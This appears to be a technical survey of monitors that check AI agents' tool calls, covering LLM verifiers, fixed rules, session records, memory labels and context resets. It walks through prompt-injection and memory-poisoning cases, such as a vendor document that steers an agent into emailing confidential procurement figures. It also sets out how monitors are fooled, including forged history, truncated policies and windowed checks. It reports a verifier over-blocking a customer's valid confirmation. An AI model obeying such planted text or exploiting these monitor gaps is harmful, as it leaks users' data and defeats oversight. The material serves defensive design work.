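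A monitor of tool calls can often wait before intervening. If it can recognise and block the harmful email just before the agent sends it, it doesn't have to stop the agent from opening the file. In that case, an early risk estimate is a better reason to warn the agent or ask for approval than to end the session. Waiting is riskier when the harm is spread over many calls or when no later check could detect it.

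### A model that reads the conversation

PolicyGuard, the system that Kang and colleagues built for customer-service agents, uses a second language model to judge each tool call that would change something. This verifier reads the conversation, the company's written policy and a model-generated checklist for the tool. It checks whether each requirement has been met, then allows the call or blocks it with a short message explaining what is missing.

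The test used 50 airline tasks, with the same model as agent and verifier. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it correctly in all four attempts. The comparison included ToolGuard, whose coded rules can query the database but can't read the conversation.

| Agent | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
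| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

PolicyGuard's gains of 12, 6 and 12 percentage points came mostly from refusing requests that broke the policy. All three agents handled all 24 of these tasks correctly with PolicyGuard, compared with 18, 23 and 18 without it. On the 26 tasks that required a legitimate change, the only improvement was two extra successes for Claude, and the overall difference could be due to chance. In larger tests on retail and telecom tasks, PolicyGuard added one success out of 114 in each domain.

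An independent verifier also seems to help. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, the gain was 4 points instead of 12.

To test the value of the conversation, Kang and colleagues removed the messages between the customer and the agent from a version of PolicyGuard without the checklist, leaving the tool calls and their results. The success rate on legitimate changes fell from 26 per cent to zero in 104 attempts, because the airline requires an explicit "yes" before each change and the verifier no longer had a record of one. Refusals became slightly more reliable, as you would expect from a check that blocks too much.

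This is stronger evidence for the value of history than SafetyDrift's results, because the model, policy and tasks stayed the same. But the verifier may not have needed the whole conversation. A record of what the customer had confirmed, like the one LeanGuard keeps, might have been enough for many of these calls.

### How the verifier goes wrong

PolicyGuard sometimes relied on the agent's claims when it should have checked the facts. It once accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, and another time it accepted a flight that didn't exist. The airline's database rejected both calls, so neither did any damage, but a different tool might have carried them out.

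PolicyGuard's verifier also blocked legitimate changes. One customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the verifier rejected this because it wasn't the literal answer "yes". In another task, it required a formal insurance offer after the customer had already declined insurance. Gemini had completed both tasks in all four attempts without PolicyGuard, but with it completed the first task once and the second twice.

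Kang and colleagues also tested text meant to mislead the agent or the verifier, using the 24 tasks that called for a refusal. In the first test, customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request. In the second, they falsely claimed that they had already completed the identity check. In the third, a note planted in tool results stated that the request was pre-approved. GPT 5.4 with PolicyGuard handled 21, 23 and 22 of the tasks correctly in all four attempts, compared with 18, 17 and 16 without it.

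The verifier's instructions are to trust tool results over the customer's claims. This helps against a lying customer but not against planted text, which arrives in a tool result. The planted note didn't directly cause any of the calls that the verifier wrongly passed, but the test used only one fixed note. An attacker who could revise the text by testing it against the verifier might do better.

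The verifier added 13 to 45 seconds to the average task, including the extra conversation after a block. It increased the cost by about 0.7 to 1.6 cents per task.

### What the judging model should read

Limiting what a verifier reads makes it harder to mislead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that judges the riskier tool calls of the company's programming agent. The model sees only the user's messages and the agent's calls. Anthropic removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions, and the agent's messages because they might lead the model to a bad decision.

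In the vendor example, this judge could still tell the two sessions apart. It would see that the agent had opened the procurement file in one and the price list in the other, even though it wouldn't see the planted text. But it couldn't check where a value came from. If an agent cancels a job whose name the user never gave, the judge can't tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up.

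Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages, so the judge saw only the calls. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for. Kang and colleagues' experiment had the same outcome.

The full check blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls that Anthropic's employees made and that the company treats as harmless. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. The judge could make the same mistake in the vendor leak, because the user did ask for an email to the sales desk.

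In August 2026, Anthropic made this check the default for several of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. They rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The figures are the company's own, but they are a reason not to treat human approval as a perfect standard.

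### Judged and fixed rules compared

A judging model can recognise consent in many different wordings. Kang and colleagues point out that the published airline policy for PCAS (the first version of Palumbo and colleagues' FORGE) searches messages for keywords, which fails when a customer phrases something differently. But they didn't test PCAS, and ToolGuard, which they did test, has no access to the conversation. Their results therefore show that a judge with access to the conversation can beat fixed rules without it, but not whether a judge beats fixed rules that also use history.

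Fixed rules are easier to inspect and give the same answer each time, but someone has to translate the policy into them correctly. PolicyGuard's generated checklist listed one free-baggage allowance as three bags instead of four. A coded rule with that error would apply the wrong limit every time. PolicyGuard's verifier had the original policy as well as the checklist, so it might detect the conflict.

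Small error rates also add up over a long session. If 0.4 per cent of harmless calls were wrongly blocked and the errors were independent, about a third of sessions with 100 checked calls would have at least one wrong block. This is tolerable if the agent can usually find another way to do the task. Anthropic's false-alarm rate is per call and SafetyDrift's is per run, so the two can't be compared directly.

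A company can use both kinds of rule. Claude Code allows some harmless tools without consulting the judge, and Anthropic has added a category of actions that the judge is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside. After three refusals in a row or twenty in total in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

A judge is safest when it runs after the fixed rules and can add a block but not remove one, as with Sapien's yes-or-no questions. But then it can't allow a legitimate call that an overly strict rule has blocked. If the company lets the judge grant exceptions, the protection for those calls is only as reliable as the judge.

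## Keeping the session record complete and trustworthy

Fixed rules and judging models both depend on an accurate record of the session. If the entry for the procurement file is missing, a monitor can't tell the vendor leak from a harmless email to a recipient the user named.

### What to record

The table lists the information that the rules in earlier sections use. Under the equivalence test, the monitor may shorten an entry only if doing so would not change any later verdict.

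| Record | Decision it serves | How much to keep |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | whether a call belongs to the task | exact text |
| Labels of data read | whether data may leave, and whether an outsider may have influenced a call | summary: the most restrictive label so far |
| Source of each item | which later events depend on it, and where to restart after an attack | exact identity, but not the content |
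| Calls and results | whether a required step has happened, and whether a value came from a lookup | one bit per required step; exact values if a later call must match them |
| Approvals | whether this particular action may go ahead | exact action, approver and deadline, and whether the agent has used the approval |
| Denials | whether the agent is retrying a refused call or passing on what a refusal revealed | a count for a limit on retries; otherwise the exact call |
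| Totals | whether another payment fits under a cap | running total; separate amounts and times for a moving period |
| Times and versions | whether a lookup or approval is still current | exact, but only the latest for each item |
| User, agent and session | whose permissions, approvals and limits apply | exact identities |

After a leak, investigators will also want the full calls and results, which the company can keep in a separate log. That log will contain another copy of the procurement figures, so it needs the same protection as the original file.

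Approvals need the most detailed records. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents with narrow permissions, ties each release of restricted data to the exact content, the destination, the versions of the source files and a deadline. Each release can be used only once and does not change the data's label.

A version number can show that a fact may be out of date, but not that it has become false. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and may be used. Either a routine audit note or a failed validation would then change the version number, so a monitor that only compares versions blocks the agent in both cases. If the record also contains the condition the agent relied on, the monitor can recheck that condition and block the agent only after a failed validation.

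### Who writes the record

The monitor should write the record itself, once when it checks a call and again when the tool returns a result. Neither the model nor the program that calls the agent should be able to add or change entries.

*Trusted Message History*, part of the documentation for the Strands Agents toolkit for building agents, explains the danger of accepting conversation history from a caller. If a web application stores the conversation on the user's device and receives it back with each request, a dishonest caller could insert a result that no tool returned, because the history includes tool calls and results as well as text. In the toolkit's Python version, history from a caller can even start a tool without querying the model. The documentation therefore advises developers to build the history in their own application or load it from storage that only the application can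 write to. A monitor that worked out its state from a caller's transcript would accept a forged approval as real.

The model's statements need similar treatment. *SafeFlow* (2026) tracks labels across several agents and lets a model's explanation point to evidence but not clear a label.

Even an honest record is incomplete if some calls bypass the monitor. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, compares four places to put it:

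- A gateway between the agent and its tools records every call that passes through it, but misses direct web requests and shell commands. It also lacks the user's request unless the application supplies it.
- Code inside the agent program has access to the request and the whole conversation, but misses calls from parts of the program that developers haven't connected to it.
- A monitor in the operating system's kernel is the hardest to bypass. It records low-level operations, such as opening a connection, and can't tell which of them amount to sending an email.
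- For an agent that runs on a vendor's servers, the customer depends on whatever the vendor's hooks report.

Errico recommends combining them, with the kernel monitor as a backstop. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which examines coding agents as if they were operating systems, gives a reason to do so. In the agents it covers, limiting which files a tool may open does not stop the agent from reaching those files in other ways.

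### The record and the context window

The agent's context is a poor substitute for a record because the harness shortens it. In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studied what happens to a policy given to the agent as text. For example, a user might tell the agent to delete release files only if a check succeeds. After many log entries and comments, the harness may drop that message or shorten it to "clean up files when appropriate", which permits deletions that the original forbade.

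He replayed recorded histories from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, covering 1,672 model calls from 90 customer-service tasks and 324 from five programming tasks. For each call, he calculated whether a policy would stay intact if the material competing for space were half, equal to or several times the space available. The table gives the share of calls at which the policy stayed intact.

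| Position of the policy and method of shortening | Half the space | Equal | 1.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected system area (one method from each framework) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Early message, AutoGen message buffer | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Early message, AutoGen token limit | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Early message, AutoGen first and last parts | 43% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
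| Early message, OpenHands rolling window | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Early message, OpenHands summary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The original runs never came close to these conditions. The material filled at most 4.4 per cent of the space in AutoGen and 11.3 per cent in OpenHands. The experiment therefore shows where a policy is safe from shortening, but not how often real agents lose a policy.

Losing the policy also didn't lead to harm in a further test. In 90 runs with five models, shortening removed or damaged the policy in 20, and no model proposed an unsafe action in any run. However, the tool descriptions contained hints about the policy every time. With only 20 affected runs, the true rate of unsafe proposals could still be as high as 14 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence, if the runs were independent).

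A protected area can run out of space. In 48 test cases, Santos-Grueiro copied the applicable policies into the context as space allowed. In 25 of them, some policies didn't fit, and the system queried the model anyway. When the system first checked that the whole set fit, it stopped in those 25 cases instead. His more elaborate design, ControlCapsule, stopped in 27 or 31 cases depending on the version, and showed no advantage over this simple check.

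A monitor outside the model can keep its full policy and record, whatever happens to the model's context. Giving the model a copy of the policy still helps, because it then makes fewer calls that get blocked. A model that judges tool calls also needs the monitor's record, because a shortened conversation may no longer include the customer's "yes" that makes a booking legitimate.

### A fixed form or a growing log

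*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the session to a form with a fixed set of possible values for each field. Before each tool call, the monitor fills in the form using the history and the pending call. It computes some fields directly, such as whether the user still has to approve something. For others, such as whether an argument came from untrusted text, a language model picks from a short list of answers. Further fields combine these values with "and", "or" and "not". Fixed rules then determine whether the call is allowed.

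The form has a finite number of combinations, so a solver can search them all before deployment for cases where the rules would break a stated requirement. This verifies the rules but not the entries the language model supplies.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which legitimate tasks often require the agent to follow a third party's instructions. A language model wrote the rules from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and half of each benchmark's attack cases, and people reviewed them. These are the results on the other half with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

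| Rules | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Written for this benchmark | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Written for the other benchmark | 22.4% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |

The rules stopped nearly all the attacks, but they blocked most legitimate work in a setting they weren't written for. A company that adopts this design should expect to write and test rules for its own tools.

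AARM, Errico's open specification for monitors, keeps a growing log instead. After each action, the record becomes

Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∪ {aₙ, oₙ, δₙ},

where aₙ is the action, oₙ is its result and δₙ is what the monitor infers from them, such as the sensitivity of the data. The log also starts with the user's request if it is available. Errico recommends that each entry include a hash of the previous one, a short code computed from its contents. If somebody later changes an old entry, the codes no longer match. This exposes tampering only if the company keeps a trusted copy of the latest code elsewhere, and it can't show whether an entry was true when the monitor wrote it.

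The specification also requires the monitor to treat data as belonging to the highest sensitivity level if nothing establishes how sensitive it is. If a rule needs a field that is still empty, the monitor must defer the call, and refuse it if the field isn't filled in time. In the vendor example, an unlabelled procurement file would therefore count as secret, whereas a monitor that treated a missing label as "public" would allow the leak.

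AARM is a list of requirements, and Errico reports no measurements of how well a system works when it meets them. One optional feature compares the meaning of an action with that of the user's request to estimate how far the action has drifted. This would probably miss the vendor leak, because the user did ask for that email.

### Memory and files that outlast the session

Suppose the vendor's document leads the agent to save a note in its long-term memory: "For supplier terms, use the procurement file." A week later, another user asks the agent to write to a vendor. The new session doesn't carry over the earlier session's labels. The agent loads its note, opens the procurement file and writes the email. The monitor has recorded a confidential read but no untrusted one. The rule blocks email only after both kinds of read, so it allows the leak.

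*Ring-0 by Default* reports that coding agents load such notes as instructions in later sessions and don't protect them from tampering. Summarising makes the problem worse. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a model's summary of a hostile page can keep the instruction but drop the suspicious wording and the fact that an outsider wrote it.

The remedy is to store labels with the memory and restore them when a later session loads it. NeuroTaint, the tracking system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), does this in an example where an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast and uses it in a report three days later. Files need labels too, as in Tether.

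*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) adds a digital signature to each memory entry, along with a list of the earlier entries that influenced it. The signature proves only who wrote the entry, so an agent's own summary of a hostile page still has a valid signature. In a scripted test, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of memory attack, while signatures combined with the lists stopped all three.

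The list depends on an estimate of how strongly one entry influenced another, and the untrusted label carries over only if the estimate is above a threshold. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the estimate starts at 0.9 and falls by 30 per cent with each further summary, reaching about 0.22 at the fifth. With a threshold of 0.3, the label would remain after one summary but be lost by the fifth.

A monitor can avoid these estimates by giving each new entry the most restrictive label in the context, but this restricts more work that is harmless. If a session also inherits every label in the agent's memory, it starts as untrusted and secret, and *AgentKernel* (2026) notes that this makes most of the memory unusable. That system labels each memory item separately, so the monitor can consider only the labels of the items the agent loads.

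*PerMIT* (2026) is stricter and gives its planning model only a reference to untrusted memory until a confirmation step accepts the text. Nobody can edit an entry, so accepting the text creates a new entry and leaves the original label on record. The protection depends on whoever confirms the text, and each confirmation takes time.

### Work passed between agents

If one agent reads the vendor's document and sends a summary to a second agent, which then opens the procurement file and writes the email, neither agent's own record contains both reads.

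Within one company, the label can travel with the message, as it does in *SafeFlow*, or both agents can share a provenance graph. Restrictions then spread from agent to agent. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated networks of agents under strict label rules. The structure of the network was closely related to how much useful work the rules prevented, with rank correlations of up to 0.96 (where 1 is a perfect match). The number of agents and the distribution of tools among them also mattered. A company could therefore try rearranging its agents before it loosens any labels, though real agents may not behave like the simulated ones.

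A message between agents must also have a verified sender. According to *Ring-0 by Default*, the coding agents it tested put the sender's name in the same text as the message and didn't authenticate it. The monitor should take the sender's identity from the connection instead.

Labels are less useful when passed between companies because the receiver can't check how the sender assigned them. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes delegation records that trace a task back to a person's authorisation, with permissions that narrow at each hand-over. Such a record can prove that a vendor's employee approved a quotation, but not that the quotation contains no planted instructions. The paper argues that a bare trust score from another company is worse than no score if the receiver accepts it without checking.

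The receiving company can treat the message as untrusted and restrict its format. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists this as a control because software can check and log a fixed format at the hand-over. For the vendor's terms, the format might allow only a number of days and a price. That would exclude a planted sentence, but also any warranty condition, and the numbers could still be false.

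### Calls that run in parallel

An agent may request several calls at once, and the monitor may check them all before any result arrives. If the purchasing agent asks to read the procurement file and send an email in the same step, the email's text can't contain the file's figures, because the model wrote it before receiving them. But calls in the same step can still leak data if they share something outside the model's context, such as a file. Suppose the agent asks to copy the procurement figures into `terms.txt` and to email `terms.txt` to the vendor. The file is still harmless when the monitor checks the email, but it may contain the figures by the time the email is sent.

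Running the calls one after another, with a new check before each, solves this but is slower. Five calls of two seconds each would take ten seconds instead of two. *Agentao* (2026), a control program for agents, runs independent calls in parallel but queues calls to the same tool. Queuing by tool would not be enough here if copying and emailing are different tools, so the monitor also needs to identify the files, accounts and approvals that calls share.

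The monitor can instead update the record when it allows a call, before the tool runs, as LeanGuard does. It would mark `terms.txt` as secret as soon as it allowed the copy, and the check on the email would use that label. For payments, the monitor would reserve the amount and release it if the payment fails. Otherwise, failed payments would use up the agent's budget.

The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) discusses transactions as a further remedy. A transaction groups several changes so that either all take effect or none do. This works for database updates, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

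When the monitor defers a call to wait for more information, AARM requires any call that depends on its result to wait too, while independent calls should continue. If too many calls are waiting, the monitor must refuse new ones.

### Events that drop out of the record

If the log keeps every event, checks get slower as the session grows. Errico suggests either summarising old events or checking only a recent window, but doesn't choose between them. AgentCore's temporal rules, for example, can cover at most the last 24 hours.

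Suppose a monitor checks only the last 20 events. The purchasing agent reads the vendor's document and the procurement file, makes 20 calls for another order, and then emails the vendor. Neither read is still in the monitor's window, so it allows the email even though the figures are still in the agent's context.

The monitor can prevent this by adding each old event to a summary, such as the two bits for the two kinds of read, before discarding it. But the restrictions then never expire, so in a long session the agent may eventually be unable to send any outside email.

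When space runs short, the monitor should discard events that permit later calls before events that restrict them. If it loses an approval, the worst result is that someone has to approve the action again, but losing a confidential read or a past payment can let a harmful call through. If a rule has a time limit, such as one that accepts a price lookup for five minutes, the monitor can safely discard events kept only for that rule once the limit has passed.

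### When a reset is legitimate

A user whose session has become too restricted may want to clear its labels and continue. This is safe only if the labelled data and everything it influenced are gone from the agent's context. Deleting the vendor's document isn't enough if the context still contains a plan the agent based on it.

*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a successful reset as one that leaves the agent in the state it would be in had it never received the data. If the data arrived at step τ, the state after step τ − 1 is clean because it cannot depend on the data. Without a reliable way to trace the data's influence inside the model, every later state is suspect, so the system must return to the state after step τ − 1 and repeat the session up to the present step, T, without the data. This takes T − τ + 1 steps. If the vendor's document arrived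 at step 90 of 100, the system repeats 11 steps instead of all 100.

They compared this method with simpler ones on three small open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- Deleting the stored memory entry had no effect. The agents still revealed the data in 86 to 100 per cent of tests, the same as with no deletion.
- Telling the agent to forget worked on a single simple question but failed whenever the researchers asked in six different ways.
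- Removing the data from its original source left traces in the model's own summaries. In 80 per cent of runs, the agent still acted on a preference the user had withdrawn.
- Repeating the session from the clean point worked as well as a complete restart and needed up to nine times less computation.

Flow labels alone didn't clean the session either, since they restrict what may leave but don't change what the model has read.

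The proof assumes that the model gives the same output each time and that the agent has changed nothing outside the session since step τ. If the agent has already emailed the vendor, a reset will not recover the figures. If it has saved a note or passed on a summary, those copies need cleaning too. The system also has to determine when the data arrived, which is one reason to record each item's source.

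It takes less work to start a new context from a short list of approved contents. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) does this after a monitor rejects an agent's work. The new context contains the trusted task, the verified facts and a structured reason for the rejection. The purchasing agent could restart with the user's request and terms that an employee has checked, without the vendor's text or its own earlier plan. It would lose any useful work that nobody had verified.

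Clearing the context justifies resetting only the labels. Spending totals must carry over because the payments have already left the account. The list of open duties must carry over too, since a decrypted backup, for example, stays on the disk until someone deletes it. Unused approvals should lapse unless the monitor can match them exactly to the action the agent proposes after the reset.
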